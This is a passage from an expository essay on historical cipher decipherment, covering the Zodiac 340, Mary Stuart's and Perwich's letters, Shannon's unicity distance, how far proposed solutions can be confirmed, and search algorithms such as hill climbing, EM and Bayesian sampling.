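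| Text of 340 symbols | Repeated pairs |
|---|---|
| The cipher, randomly shuffled (average) | 20 |
| The cipher, neighbouring symbols | 25 |
| Artificial homophonic ciphers (average) | 34.5 |
| The cipher, symbols 19 places apart | 37 |

Van Eycke and a forum user called daikon independently noticed the peak at 19 in the summer of 2015. It suggested that the killer had also rearranged the letters, separating ones that belonged together. Rearranging letters instead of replacing them is called transposition. Both men first tried the best-known kind, in which the writer shuffles the columns of a grid, but it failed.

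Sam Blake, an Australian mathematician, joined David Oranchak in 2019. Blake enumerated billions of possible reading orders and kept those that produced many repeated pairs. The two men ran these through solving programs, partly on a supercomputer at the University of Melbourne. They then allowed for the possibility that the killer had divided the grid into sections. Neither approach seemed to work, but they worried that they had overlooked a success among the results, so they collected 655,088 of the variations and reran them with better settings.

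They started on 2 December 2020. By the next day, one result was still mostly gibberish but contained the phrases "HOPE YOU ARE", "TRYING TO CATCH ME" and "OR THE GAS CHAMBER". Its reading order starts at the top left of a block of nine rows and moves one row down and two columns across each time, wrapping round at the edges. Each row has 17 symbols, so each move covers 19 places, which accounts for the peak.

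The program still could not solve those nine rows alone, because they contain 63 different symbols in only 153 places. Oranchak therefore fixed the three phrases as cribs, which gave the meanings of 27 symbols. The program then quickly found nearly all of the rest.

The second block of nine rows uses the same order, but the killer skipped a symbol in one line and left the words LIFE IS out of the rearrangement. He wrote the last two rows without the diagonal order but reversed some of the words. These irregularities had already delayed the solvers by months. In May 2020, Van Eycke proposed a nearly correct reading order, which raised the count of repeated pairs from 25 to 42, but the killer's mistakes kept AZdecrypt from solving the cipher when he ran it.

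### Mary Stuart's misfiled letters

The French national library wrongly listed a large set of papers in cipher as relating to Italy and dating from the first half of the sixteenth century (Strickland, 2023). The papers included 57 letters that Mary, Queen of Scots, sent from captivity in England between 1578 and 1584, most of them to the French ambassador. Historians knew that some of her letters were missing, as Lasry, Biermann and Tomokiyo (2023) note in *Deciphering Mary Stuart's lost letters from 1578-1584*, but they had no reason to look for them among papers listed as Italian.

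George Lasry, Norbert Biermann and Satoshi Tomokiyo were looking for unread ciphers of any kind when they found a nomenclator with homophones. Lasry told Scientific American that they worked in phases, as if peeling an onion. The deciphered text was in French. According to Archaeology Magazine (2023), the writer used feminine forms for herself and mentioned "my son", captivity and Francis Walsingham, Elizabeth I's spymaster. These clues led the codebreakers to identify her as Mary, Queen of Scots.

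The catalogue entry was a much less damaging mistake than Rejewski's. It gave the wrong language, and a solver can test another language by running the program again, as the Copiale team did 43 times. The harm came earlier, because the entry hid the letters from the historians who would have cared most about them. Michigan Public (2023) quotes the solvers' figure of about 50,000 words of deciphered text, enough to leave little doubt about who was writing.

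### Perwich's padding

On 9 April 1670 William Perwich, a minor English diplomat in Paris, wrote to Lord Arlington, one of Charles II's Secretaries of State. His letter included 22 lines of seemingly random letters. In August 2025 Selman published a transcription in *Hidden in plain sight*, on the National Archives' blog, and invited readers to solve it. E was the most common letter, as it is in English, so she was reasonably sure this was a transposition cipher. An online solver gave her only gibberish.

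Tomokiyo, of the Mary Stuart team, counted 500 characters in William Perwich's cipher, exactly enough to fill a grid of 25 by 20. He tried that size and others by hand, looking for an arrangement that would bring the Qs and Us together. On 19 September he reported on his blog, Cryptiana, that he had failed (*An Undeciphered Transposition Cipher of William Perwich, an English Agent in Paris*, 2025).

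Eight days later, Biermann suggested that each line was a single column of the original grid, with a varying number of nulls at the end. The next day, Lasry ran his solver on lines cut to 21 characters and immediately got a promising result (Cryptiana, *Solution of William Perwich's Transposition Cipher (1/2)*, 2025). The team still had to drop the first line, put some columns in order and add two letters Perwich had left out. Cryptiana (2025) also gives a nearly identical solution that Matthew Brown, working alone, sent in on 28 September.

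Selman's transcription is enough to show how the cipher works. The first and last lines are padding. The second characters of the other twenty lines are

g s i o f l o r g e t a n u i yt ye h c k

where yt and ye are abbreviations for "that" and "the". With the lines in the right order, they become

u c h yt ye k i n g i s o f l a t e g r o

This is part of "much that the king is of late growne". The third characters of the lines, read in the same order, continue the sentence with "wne cool tewards ym & giue". An order that produced readable text in one row by chance would be very unlikely to do so in the next.

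In *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years* (2025), Selman explains that the number of Qs showed that some of the characters were padding. There were eight Qs, far too many for English, and six were near the right-hand margin. The solved text has only one, in "consequently", so the other seven, which Tomokiyo had been trying to pair with Us, were padding. The total of 500 characters was also a coincidence, since only about 420 belong to the message.

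### What the cases have in common

| Case | Time | People and means |
|---|---|---|
| Enigma | Autumn 1932 to around the new year | One mathematician, a commercial machine, daily intercepts and two months of keys |
| Copiale | "Quite a long time" on the first theory alone, as Knight told USC (2011) | Three researchers, 16 typed-up pages and their own program |
| Zodiac 340 | 51 years, the last two with Blake's reading orders | Three private citizens, online forums, solving programs and a supercomputer |
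| Mary Stuart | Published about 440 years after she wrote | Three researchers, their own codebreaking methods and 57 letters |
| Perwich | 355 years, but 55 days from the public challenge | A team of three and one man alone, with software, handwork and a single letter |

As with Urquhart's numbers, the longest times in the table mostly reflect neglect. The 1903 printed edition of Perwich's letters left out the paragraph in cipher without indicating the omission, so few people knew there was anything to solve. The Zodiac cipher is the only one of the five that large numbers of people seriously tried and failed to solve.

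More searching did not help codebreakers while their assumption was wrong. Rejewski repeated his calculation on one day's messages after another, and the Copiale team tried 43 languages. In 2007 Oranchak published a web tool that let visitors try their own symbol values on the Zodiac cipher. The tool assumed plain substitution, and he and his co-authors now say that its users were "always doomed to failure". An AI agent that met each failure with a bigger search would likewise stay stuck on its wrong assumption, however much work its log showed.

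It is much harder to say when a failed search should make a solver change course. A good practice is to try the same method on an artificial cipher of the supposed type. If it works there but fails on the real text, the supposed type is probably wrong. This was true of the Zodiac cipher. The Copiale team got the same result from this check, but their homophonic theory was right. Their program had failed because the real cipher also had spaces, a doubling sign and symbols for several letters, which a simple homophonic model does not allow for. Van Eycke's program also rejected his reading order of May 2020, which was nearly right.

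In two of the cases, codebreakers began to correct their wrong assumptions because of small oddities that anyone could have counted (the pairs 19 places apart and the Qs in the margin). Rejewski had no such clue. His cycles failed to match, and he had to work out which of his assumptions to doubt. The Copiale team could not have recognised the spaces until they had deciphered the words on either side, and nobody could read the names in Mary's letters until the letters were deciphered. In both cases, the decisive clue became available only as the decipherment progressed.

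Oddities can also mislead. The Zodiac cipher contains two matching shapes, like backwards Ls, formed by repeated groups of three symbols. They have no known connection to the encryption method, though for years people took them as a clue to it. Oranchak found such shapes in only about one of every 237,000 random shuffles, but as he and his colleagues point out, someone who looks for enough kinds of pattern will always find a rare one. The killer had used diagonal transposition, but in 2009 an FBI cryptanalyst noted that repeated symbols were much scarcer along the rows than down the columns, which seemed to be evidence against it.

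All of the solvers kept some of their earlier work when they dropped a wrong assumption. Rejewski changed one permutation and kept his equations, and Ventris kept his grid when he gave up the Etruscan hypothesis. Biermann and Lasry kept the idea of a grid with shuffled columns and changed only their view of which characters belonged in it. The Copiale team's chart of similar symbols stayed just as useful, because it didn't depend on whether the Roman letters were the message.

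### What the accounts leave out

Like Ventris and Chadwick, Rejewski tidied his story. He published two accounts within about a year of each other, and only the memoir mentions that he had assumed the wrong wiring. The mathematical paper, which acknowledges that it simplifies, leaves the entry drum out of its equations and mentions it only in a closing remark. It gives two possible reasons for cycles that don't match, a calculation error or a movement of the middle rotor. It omits the real reason, which was the wrong wiring, and the fact that this mistake nearly ended the project. But Rejewski wrote the memoir almost fifty years after the work, and he admitted that he had forgotten some of what he knew at the time.

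Details also change as other people retell them. The Copiale paper lists 43 languages, while the university's press release gives 80. In the Perwich case, the solvers didn't mention the Qs in their first report, written while they were still polishing the text. There they wrote that Biermann's idea matched the use of nulls in instructions to two other English diplomats. The Qs appear in Selman's later account for the public. The Qs and the instructions may both have played a part, but a clue visible on the page makes a better story than a comparison with other people's cipher instructions. A 2017 television series on the Zodiac Killer presented a partial solution, since rejected, and its producers cut the objections of their own codebreaking team.

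Records of failed attempts mostly disappear. The Polish effort of 1928 left only a few densely written sheets of paper and the commercial machine. Oranchak and colleagues mention a 2013 study that tested its method on several ciphers, including the first Zodiac cipher, but didn't report the presumably negative result for the second. Tomokiyo's post of 19 September 2025 is unusual because he published it before anyone knew the answer, so hindsight could not have shaped it. It shows which grids he tried and that he took the Qs to be real letters.

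This leads to survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the successes. Histories of decipherment are mostly about people who dropped a wrong assumption and then succeeded. They contain little about people who dropped a right one too soon, whose notes would look just as flexible. This makes changing one's mind seem more effective than it is. The Zodiac cipher is a partial exception, because it was so famous that many failed attempts were published. The FBI was already trying substitution combined with transposition in December 1969. Academic studies by Yi (2014) and Zhong (2016) combined substitution with a shuffling of columns. None of these attempts solved the cipher, even though they had all dropped the assumption that held everyone else back.

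## How can anyone tell that a decipherment is right?

A solver who drops a wrong assumption may replace it with another wrong one. Readable text does not prove that a decipherment is right, since ALL IS WELL and ILL AS WELL both fit the same nine numbers. A readable result is stronger evidence when the solver had fewer other keys to choose from and the chosen key has to make sense of more text. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon related these two quantities in a formula for the unicity distance.

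### How much text is enough?

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. A simple substitution on 26 letters has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. The uncertainty of the key, written H(K), is the base-2 logarithm of that number, or about 88.4 bits.

The other quantity is the redundancy of the language, D. A letter picked at random from 26 carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information. A letter in an English text carries much less, because the letters around it make it partly predictable. For example, the letter after q is usually u. *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (Lin, 2024) uses the conventional figure of 1.5 bits for English text, so D is 4.7 − 1.5 = 3.2 bits per letter.

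The formula follows in four steps.

1. There are 2^(4.7N) possible strings of N letters.
2. About 2^(1.5N) of them are sensible English, so a random string is sensible with a probability of about 2^(−3.2N).
3. Suppose that every wrong key turns the ciphertext into a random string. The expected number of wrong keys that give sensible text is then about 2^(H(K) − DN).
4. That number falls to one when DN equals H(K), so the unicity distance is U = H(K)/D.

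For simple substitution, 88.4 divided by 3.2 gives about 28 letters. The formula predicts some 22 million wrong keys that produce sensible English at 20 letters, but less than one at 28. At 40 letters, the chance of even one is about one in a trillion.

A homophonic cipher needs more text. The Zodiac Killer's second cipher is 340 characters long and uses 63 different symbols. If each symbol can stand for any of the 26 letters, the key has about 296 bits (63 × 4.7), and the unicity distance is about 93 letters. The solvers also ran their program on about 655,000 possible reading orders, but choosing among them adds only about 19 bits, or six letters. Oranchak and colleagues cite a fuller estimate by Joachim von zur Gathen, who calculated the contribution of each part of the killer's system and also found that 340 characters were well beyond the unicity distance.

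A text can be long enough to have only one solution but too short for anyone to find it. The first nine rows of the Zodiac cipher contain 153 symbols, well over the 93 needed for a single solution, yet the solvers needed cribs to read them.

Some ciphers never reach the threshold. If the key is a random string as long as the message, each new letter adds 4.7 bits of uncertainty about the key but only 3.2 bits of redundancy. If the key is a passage of ordinary English, each letter adds only about 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so the message should be solvable. Tomokiyo, who had tried to read Perwich's letter by hand, doubted that anyone could solve such a cipher in practice and posted a challenge on 1 February 2026. According to Cryptiana, Matthew Brown had solved it by 7 February, and his solution contained far more than the 20 consecutive words Tomokiyo had asked for.

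### What the formula leaves out

Wrong keys do not produce truly random strings, because two keys that differ only in letters the message never uses give the same reading. Lin's example is ATTACK AT DAWN, which has seven different letters, so only 31.6 of the key's 88.4 bits affect its ciphertext. A solver can therefore have the right message without the whole key.

The redundancy of 3.2 bits is also an average for long texts, and the first few letters of a passage are harder to predict because they have little context. For example, a cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet has only 26 keys, so the formula gives a unicity distance of one and a half letters. But even four letters can have more than one plausible solution, because CREA, from "increases", becomes PERN, from "supernova", when each letter moves 13 places.

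Knowing what the message might be reduces the number of letters needed to identify it. Lin took passages from six novels as the complete list of possible messages and checked every candidate. More than 99 per cent of the passages were identifiable at 18 letters, ten fewer than the formula's estimate. Someone deciphering an unknown diplomat's correspondence has no such list, so 18 letters would be an unsafe standard for historical work.

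A proposed solution can be wrong even when the ciphertext is far longer than the threshold. The formula counts only the keys of one kind of cipher and the texts of one language, but a solver can allow other keys and texts. If a reader accepts odd spellings and broken grammar, for example, the acceptable texts might carry 2.5 bits per letter instead of 1.5. The redundancy would then fall to 2.2 bits per letter, and a cipher with 63 symbols would need about 135 letters.

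Letting a solver rearrange letters freely weakens the evidence even more. A row of 17 letters, as in the Zodiac cipher, supplies about 54 bits of redundancy. Those letters can be ordered in up to 17! ways, so specifying one order takes up to 48 bits, or somewhat less when letters repeat. A solver who may reorder each row freely has therefore used up most of the evidence in it. This is why Oranchak and colleagues stress that their solution follows a methodical reading order and has no forced words. The killer's mistakes do require some exceptions, but these use up little of the evidence. Specifying where he skipped one symbol in a block of 153 takes about seven bits, roughly the redundancy that two letters supply.

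### The Playfair challenges

A series of Playfair cipher puzzles shows what happens near the threshold. The cipher encrypts two letters at a time, using a 25-letter square in which I and J share a place. Klaus Schmeh, who blogs about ciphers, challenged his readers with shorter and shorter English messages. In *New records for Playfair solutions*, Bean and Helm (2025) recount the history of these challenges and describe their own work on the last two.

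| Letters | Solver | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | George Lasry | Same day |
| 40 | Nils Kopal | Same day |
| 30 | Magnus Ekhall | 141 days |
| 28 | Magnus Ekhall | 62 days |
| 26 | Konstantin Hamidullin | 25 days |
| 24 | Bean and Helm, with a hint | More than four years |
| 22 | Bean and Helm, with a hint | More than two years |

In messages as short as 26 letters, the right answer stood out once someone found it. The 26-letter message WAIT FOR FURTHER INSTRUCTIONS scored higher than any other candidate in both word-based language models that Bean and Helm used, and in every model based on sequences of six or more letters.

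Scores alone did not identify the intended answers for texts of 24 and 22 letters. The two men scored about 4 billion candidate readings for the longer text and 1.8 billion for the shorter. The best included AND PERHAPS HE'S COLLECTING and WOULD EVERYONE CARE FOR IT, which are both good English. They sent Schmeh their top million for each text, and he told them how far down one of the lists the intended answers were. They chose FIND DEAD DROPS BELOW BRIDGE and MONEY IS HIDDEN BEHIND HUT only after getting this hint and reading through thousands of candidates. The search program had produced the first of these only once in more than a year, with a score of 503 against a cut-off of 500.

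A 1977 estimate puts the unicity distance of the Playfair cipher at 22.69 letters, so Bean and Helm note that the 24-letter message should have been identifiable. But that estimate is only approximate. The Playfair square has 24! distinct arrangements, or about 79 bits, because cyclically shifting its rows or columns doesn't change the encryption. With a redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter, that gives a threshold of nearly 25 letters. Schmeh had also left out words such as "the" to save space, which made the messages less predictable than normal English and raised the threshold further. A tester should therefore treat a text within a few letters of the threshold as ambiguous.

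### Which solutions can others confirm?

The formula works best for ciphers with a definite key. In his 2025 typology, Láng sorts historical systems by how far others can confirm a proposed solution. He prefers "confirm" to "verify" because later evidence may overturn even a well-supported reading.

| System | What can confirm a solution | How false solutions arise |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution with one alphabet, or several in a fixed sequence | The key reads another part of the text | Guesses about language and spelling |
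| Homophonic substitution | The same, if the text is long enough | Too many symbols for a short text |
| Transposition | A regular rule accounts for every character | The solver picks out a few letters and ignores the rest |
| Book cipher | The right edition of the right book | The solver hides counting errors |
| Nomenclator or code | The values fit other passages and the historical context | The solver guesses words that suit the theme |
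| Artificial language | Other people learn the vocabulary and read new pages | Almost any vocabulary can be made to fit |

The Zodiac cipher has had both a rejected and an accepted solution. A noted historian of cryptography proposed a reading of its first half, but other specialists did not accept it. Láng explains that when a text of about 170 characters has nearly 100 symbols, the same letter rarely gets the same symbol twice, so there is little to check. With that many symbols, the unicity distance would be about 147 letters, which leaves almost no room for the solver to make any other choice. But the cipher has only 63 symbols, for which 170 characters would be comfortably enough, so length alone can't explain why the reading failed. The 2020 solution covered the whole text with a regular rule. Other people tested it and got similar results, and the FBI confirmed it.

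When Shannon's formula is used to measure whether a solution is reliable, someone still has to judge whether the text is sensible and whether the solver made choices that the calculation did not count. Láng therefore goes too far in calling the formula an entirely objective measure.

Codes are harder to confirm than ciphers because each value affects so little of the text. A wrong letter in a simple substitution garbles words on every line, but a mistaken code word affects only the few places where its number occurs, and context may not reveal the mistake. Láng writes that even in the best case, there are usually one or two code symbols that nobody can identify.

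Perwich's letter of 1670 mixes the two, with code numbers among its transposed letters. In Brown's version, as Cryptiana prints it, "the 61" told his brother not to oppose "madams going for 40". From the context, 61 is probably the French king and 40 England, but the letter has only a few words against which to test either guess.

Values for syllables can be nearly as misleading. While reconstructing a Venetian cipher of 1552, Tomokiyo read one symbol as "in", which fitted two separate places, "Domino" and "in Italiano". He was close to finishing when he realised that it meant "no", the last syllable of both "Domino" and "Italiano".

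Artificial languages are at the far end of the scale. The Rohonc Codex is an illustrated manuscript in an unknown script, which the Hungarian researchers Gábor Tokai and Levente Király read as a religious text in an invented language. In their reading, one group of symbols can mean "we", "man" or "you". Láng nevertheless finds their solution convincing, because vocabulary from one part of the book can be used to read other parts. The deciphered text includes known prayers, as well as numbers that match the Gospels, such as five loaves, two fish and twelve baskets. Tokai and Király have put their dictionary and the whole manuscript online, so anyone willing to learn the vocabulary can test their solution.

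### The Armstrong letter of 1808

On 20 February 1808 John Armstrong, the American minister in Paris, sent a letter in code to James Madison, then Secretary of State. Scholars can read many of his other letters to Madison with a key they reconstructed from decoded material. Cryptiana's *Decoding Armstrong's Letter* (2025) explains that this one is in a different code.

The Association of Former Intelligence Officers (AFIO), an American group, invited its members to solve it. In May 2025 AFIO announced that one member, Yaacov Apelbaum, had succeeded, and published a 60-word text with a table of 56 numbers and their meanings. In the text, Armstrong complains that France has closed its ports to American ships and that its ministry "has given no assurance" of satisfaction.

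The table gives more than one number to each of nine words. That alone is not suspicious, because a careful code maker might use homophones for common words. But the table has three numbers each for "have" and "to", which occur only twice each in the text, and two for "this", which occurs once. If the published text is complete, three of these numbers correspond to no word in it.

Conversely, the text contains "seamen", "examined", "not", "we", "shall" and "receive", but the table has no number for any of them. The table does have a number for "nor", which is not in the text and may be a misprint for "not". According to the announcement, Apelbaum also left some numbers without a meaning because they stand in "non-essential or supplemental positions", but nobody can know that a number is non-essential without knowing what it means.

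The more basic problem is that the numbers hardly ever repeat. To match the published text, the number for "our" must occur twice, and so must one of the numbers for "the". Every other number in the table can occur only once. Lin proves that a simple substitution reveals only which positions hold the same letter. Similarly, a code that numbers its words at random reveals only where numbers repeat. Some code makers numbered their words alphabetically, which gives a solver a further check, but the numbers in this table follow no such order. With so few repetitions, a huge number of other 60-word letters would fit equally well. For example, changing the meaning of 246 from "no" to "full" produces an equally fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, in which the ministry has given full assurance of satisfaction.

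AFIO lists five checks on the solution:

- The sentences are grammatical and coherent, and suit the period.
- The themes and wording resemble Armstrong's letters of July 1804 and June 1806.
- Frequent numbers stand for common words such as "the", "this" and "have".
- The text flows naturally.
- The unread numbers do not affect the main meaning.

Most of these checks concern whether the text sounds like Armstrong, and a solver who chooses words to sound like Armstrong will pass them. The two older letters are not independent evidence either, because AFIO's *President Madison Encrypted Letter Contest* had given them to contestants as help. The frequency check is based on almost no data, since "this" occurs once in the text and "have" twice. None of the five checks applies the table to a passage that Apelbaum had not already used.

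The announcement also copies a mistake from the contest notice, which calls Armstrong Secretary of War and Madison president, although neither man held that office yet. The title of Champagny's *Letter from M. Champagny, the French minister for exterior relations*, printed in 1808, correctly describes Armstrong as the American minister at Paris. The supposed letter also refers to "your seamen" and later to "our shipping", which is odd because Armstrong and Madison served the same government.

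On 22 October 2025, five months after the announcement, Cryptiana reported that Angela Kreider, the editor of Madison's papers at the University of Virginia, was still looking for a solution. She had either not heard of Apelbaum's solution or not accepted it. The same post mentions graphic symbols scattered among the numbers, which might be shorthand or a separate cipher. Apelbaum's table contains only numbers and does not explain the symbols.

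Cryptiana had reported no solution to the letter by mid-March 2026, and no accepted one appears to have followed by early December. The letter may be too short to solve by analysis. *Decoding Diplomacy* (2014) describes early American code sheets with 600 to 1,700 entries, and a single letter can use only a small part of them.

The best hope may be to find another document in the same code, along with its decipherment. A French ambassador's letter of 1574 was on Tomokiyo's list of unsolved ciphers until Sergey Ryabov found a letter of 1578 in the same cipher, with the decipherment written in the margin. A similar find for Armstrong's code would give solvers real values to start from and show at once whether Apelbaum's table was right.

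### Checks for a grader

A grader should first ask for a fixed key. The solver hands over every symbol value, null, exception and reading rule, and someone else applies them without making further decisions. The Beale ciphers, three lists of numbers from an American treasure story, show why. In the 1880s James Ward published a clear reading of one list, in which each number stood for the first letter of the word at that position in the Declaration of Independence. Láng reports that later researchers who numbered the words themselves got a much more garbled text. Ward's version works only with a particular copy of the Declaration and a set of counting errors that he never mentioned. Many people now suspect that he wrote the cipher himself.

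Once the key is fixed, the grader can try it on held-out text. Even a short passage is a powerful test because the solver can no longer adjust the key to fit it. By the earlier reasoning, a wrong key has a chance of about 2^(−32), or one in four billion, of turning ten new letters into sensible English, though the true odds are less extreme for so short a passage. A key with only a few wrong values will still produce mostly readable text, so the grader should count errors as well as check whether the result makes sense. The tripod tablet from Pylos provided such a test for Linear B. Armstrong's letter could not provide one on its own, because a table made from one half would have almost no numbers in common with the other half.

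Replication is useful if the solvers are independent, as Brown and the team of three were with Perwich's letter. Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence. Bean and Helm's two word-based models, one trained on books and the other on web pages, both incorrectly ranked WOULD EVERYONE CARE FOR IT first for the 22-letter message. Two copies of one AI model would be even more likely to make the same mistake because they share the same training. Outside criticism can partly make up for a lack of independent replication, as it did within days for the proposed reading of Urquhart's numbers.

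The grader also needs to count the solver's free choices, including any that do not appear in the key. A choice made once, such as the value of a symbol, adds a fixed number of bits, which the evidence from a long enough text will outweigh. A choice made every time a symbol occurs keeps adding bits. For example, the reader has to pick among three meanings each time the Rohonc group for "we", "man" or "you" appears, which adds about 1.6 bits. The critics of Linear B's spelling rules worried about this kind of freedom. The count should also include failed attempts. A solver who tries a thousand cipher types and reports the one that gave a readable line has made a choice worth about ten bits.

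Finally, some texts do not contain enough evidence to determine a solution, and a solver who recognises this deserves credit. An honest solver of the 22-letter Playfair message would have listed plausible readings and said that the text gave no way to choose between them. Tomokiyo often makes this kind of judgement. He transcribed a page from Marshal Berthier to Napoleon, estimated that its code had about 1,200 entries, and wrote that it would be hard to solve from that page alone.

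If a test gives no credit for such an answer, the agent loses nothing by submitting a fluent guess, and somebody else has to check it. Jim Sanborn, who made the Kryptos sculpture at the CIA's headquarters, has had this problem with its unsolved fourth passage of 97 characters. According to Cryptiana, he received tens of thousands of claimed solutions as people began sending him meaningless ones generated by AI, and he started charging $50 to consider each one.

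## Which parts of decipherment can conventional algorithms do?

Programs could find the keys of many historical ciphers long before today's AI models existed. They try a key, score the text it produces, change the key and repeat. The score usually comes from a language model, in the older sense of a table of how likely different sequences of letters or words are in a language. A programmer can build a simple one by counting the letter pairs in a long novel. Designers of a test of long investigation need to know how much of a decipherment these programs can do, because an agent that only has to run one doesn't need to investigate for long.

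### Searching for a key

The simplest kind of search is hill climbing. For a simple substitution cipher, it works like this:

1. Assign letters to the symbols at random.
2. Decode the text and add up the scores of its letter pairs.
3. Swap the letters of two symbols and score the text again.
4. Keep the swap if the score has risen, and otherwise undo it.
5. When no swap raises the score, note the key and restart from a new random one. After many restarts, choose the key with the highest score.

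In this example, the solver knows that the four symbols in the ciphertext 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 1 3 4 1 2 stand for E, H, N and T. The letter-pair scores are invented but roughly follow English. TH and HE score 8 points each; EN, NT and TE score 7; NE scores 6; ET, 5; HT, 4; EH, 2; HN, 1; and TN and NH, 0.

| Run | Letters for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Text | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | H, N, T, E | HNTEHNTHTEHN | 47 | Random start |
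| A | N, H, T, E | NHTENHTNTENH | 43 | Undone |
| A | E, N, T, H | ENTHENTETHEN | 79 | Kept, but no further swap helps |
| B | T, N, H, E | TNHETNHTHETN | 38 | Random start |
| B | T, N, E, H | TNEHTNETEHTN | 36 | Undone |
| B | T, E, H, N | TEHNTEHTHNTE | 53 | Kept |
| B | T, H, E, N | THENTHETENTH | 80 | Kept |

Run A ends at a local peak, a wrong key that no single swap can improve. To reach the right key from there, the program would have to swap T with E and H with N, but either swap alone lowers the score below 40. Three of the 24 possible keys are wrong peaks like this one, so the program needs restarts. Many programs also accept a worse key now and then to escape such peaks.

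The right reading, THEN THE TENTH, scores only one point more than the next best, and a slightly different scoring table could have reversed the result. A longer text would normally widen the gap. With 26 letters there are 325 swaps to try at each step instead of six, but a computer can try them all quickly.

### Expectation maximisation

Hill climbing works with one key at a time. Expectation maximisation, or EM, instead keeps a table of probabilities for every pairing of a letter with a symbol, and improves the whole table in each round. Knight, Nair and colleagues (2006), in *Unsupervised Analysis for Decipherment Problems*, applied it to several kinds of decipherment. They start from Bayes' rule:

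P(p | c) ∝ P(p) × P(c | p)

Here p is a possible plaintext and c is the ciphertext. P(p) is the probability of the plaintext according to the language model. P(c | p) is the probability that this plaintext would produce the ciphertext, which depends on the unknown key. If s(c₁ | p₁) is the probability that the first letter is written with the first symbol, and so on, then

P(c) = Σ P(p) × s(c₁ | p₁) × s(c₂ | p₂) × … × s(cₙ | pₙ)

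where the sum covers every possible plaintext. EM adjusts the values of s to make P(c) as large as it can. In each round, it works out how probable each plaintext is under the current table, counts how often each letter would go with each symbol, and turns the counts into a new table.

Suppose only two readings of the small cipher above are still plausible, THENTHETENTH with probability 0.75 and ENTHENTETHEN with probability 0.25. The symbol 1 occurs four times and means T in the more likely reading, which gives that pairing a count of 4 × 0.75 = 3. The symbol 3 occurs three times and means T in the other reading, which gives a count of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The new estimate of the probability that T is written as 1 is therefore 3/(3 + 0.75) = 0.8. The next round starts from the new table and gives THEN THE TENTH a higher probability.

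A program could never list every possible plaintext of a few hundred letters. But the plaintexts share most of their letter pairs, so the program can reuse partial sums, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text times the square of the alphabet's size.

Knight and colleagues tried the method on an encrypted encyclopedia article of 417 letters. With a language model based on letter pairs from 70,000 characters of news, the program made 68 errors and produced "wecitherkent is the analysis of wocoments pritten in ancient buncquges". They kept the basic method and cut the errors to 10 by counting groups of three letters instead of two, using 1.5 million characters of news, making better allowance for rare combinations, and giving the substitution table more weight in choosing the final text. In a further experiment, they used the partly correct result to find related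 English texts on the web, retrained the language model on those, and got a perfect decipherment.

They also found that running EM for longer could make the result worse. With a weak language model, the program found mostly correct values early on, then made some of them wrong by forcing the text to match the expected letter frequencies. P(c), the program's measure of success, kept rising as this happened, so it couldn't be used to detect the decline.

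### Bayesian sampling

EM can spread a letter's probability over many symbols, although a real key usually gives each letter only a few. Ravi and Knight (2011), in *Bayesian Inference for Zodiac and Other Homophonic Ciphers*, built a preference for such keys into their calculation:

P(cᵢ | pᵢ) = (β × P₀(cᵢ | pᵢ) + C(pᵢ, cᵢ)) / (β + C(pᵢ))

C(pᵢ) is the number of times the letter has occurred so far in the proposed plaintext, and C(pᵢ, cᵢ) is the number of times this symbol stood for it. P₀ is each symbol's probability before any evidence, which is 1/54 if the cipher has 54 symbols. Ravi and Knight set β at 0.01. If T has occurred nine times, six of them as one symbol, the formula gives that symbol a probability of about 0.67 next time. A symbol that has never stood for T gets about one in 49,000. The program can still give T a new symbol, but only if the resulting text is much better.

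The program then repeatedly picks a symbol and draws a new letter for it at random, favoring more probable letters. It changes the letter everywhere the symbol occurs, because changing one place at a time would waste effort on keys that give the same symbol different letters. Less probable letters are drawn more often at the start, and the draws become more selective over 5,000 rounds, which helps the program avoid local peaks.

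Ravi and Knight tested this on the Zodiac Killer's first cipher, which has 408 characters and 54 symbols. There are about 3 × 10⁷⁶ ways to assign letters to the symbols. The language model combined a list of 9,881 common words with letter sequences, so that the search could tolerate misspellings such as PARADICE. Because the cipher has no spaces, a second step tried adding and removing word breaks. The program solved the cipher without human help and with only small errors, such as MOAT for MOST. Some of the killer's symbols stand for more than one letter, which the method does not allow for. Oranchak's earlier automatic solution, published in 2008, used words from the known plaintext, so it was not a real test of decipherment.

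Kevin Knight's list *Decipherment Articles* includes similar work on harder systems, such as ciphers keyed with a running text (2012), historical dictionary codes (2020) and Enigma (2026).

### Lost languages

A script can be treated as a cipher for sounds if its language is known. Knight and colleagues tried this on 6,980 characters of *Don Quixote*, using a program that had statistics on sequences of Spanish sounds but no spelling rules. The program got about 7 per cent of the sounds wrong, but the result was still easy to understand when a speech synthesiser read it aloud.

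They then pretended not to know the language and asked only which letters were vowels. The program divided the letters into the right two groups but labelled the vowels as consonants and vice versa. It had found a real pattern, much as Kober did with her endings, but the data contained nothing to identify which group was which.

Snyder, Barzilay and Knight (2010), in *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment*, tried their method on Ugaritic. They explain the idea with a made-up language that resembles English but is written in digits. In it, 15234 means "asked", 1525 means "asks" and 4352 means "desk", but the solver doesn't know this. The endings -34 and -5 both follow 152-, so they might be -ed and -s. If so, 3 is e, 4 is d and 5 is s, and 4352 becomes "des" plus an unknown letter. "Desk" fits, so 2 is k, and 152- must be "ask". Their program does this kind of reasoning with probabilities,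 moving between letters, endings and whole words. It also favours mappings between the alphabets in which each letter has only one or two counterparts.

The program matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters to the right Hebrew ones, compared with 22 for an earlier method based on EM. It also found the right Hebrew word for 60.4 per cent of the Ugaritic words with a known Hebrew cognate (a word with the same origin). But only 2,155 of the 7,386 distinct words in the collection had one, so the program translated less than a fifth of the vocabulary.

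The researchers had also completed important steps in advance. They gave the program a clean transcription divided into words, and a Hebrew lexicon with the prefixes and suffixes already marked. Most importantly, they told it to compare Ugaritic with Hebrew. The original decipherers had to infer that the language was Semitic from where the tablets were found. They also had a clue that a word list would not contain. One inscription was on an axe, and Hans Bauer correctly guessed that it included the word for "axe".

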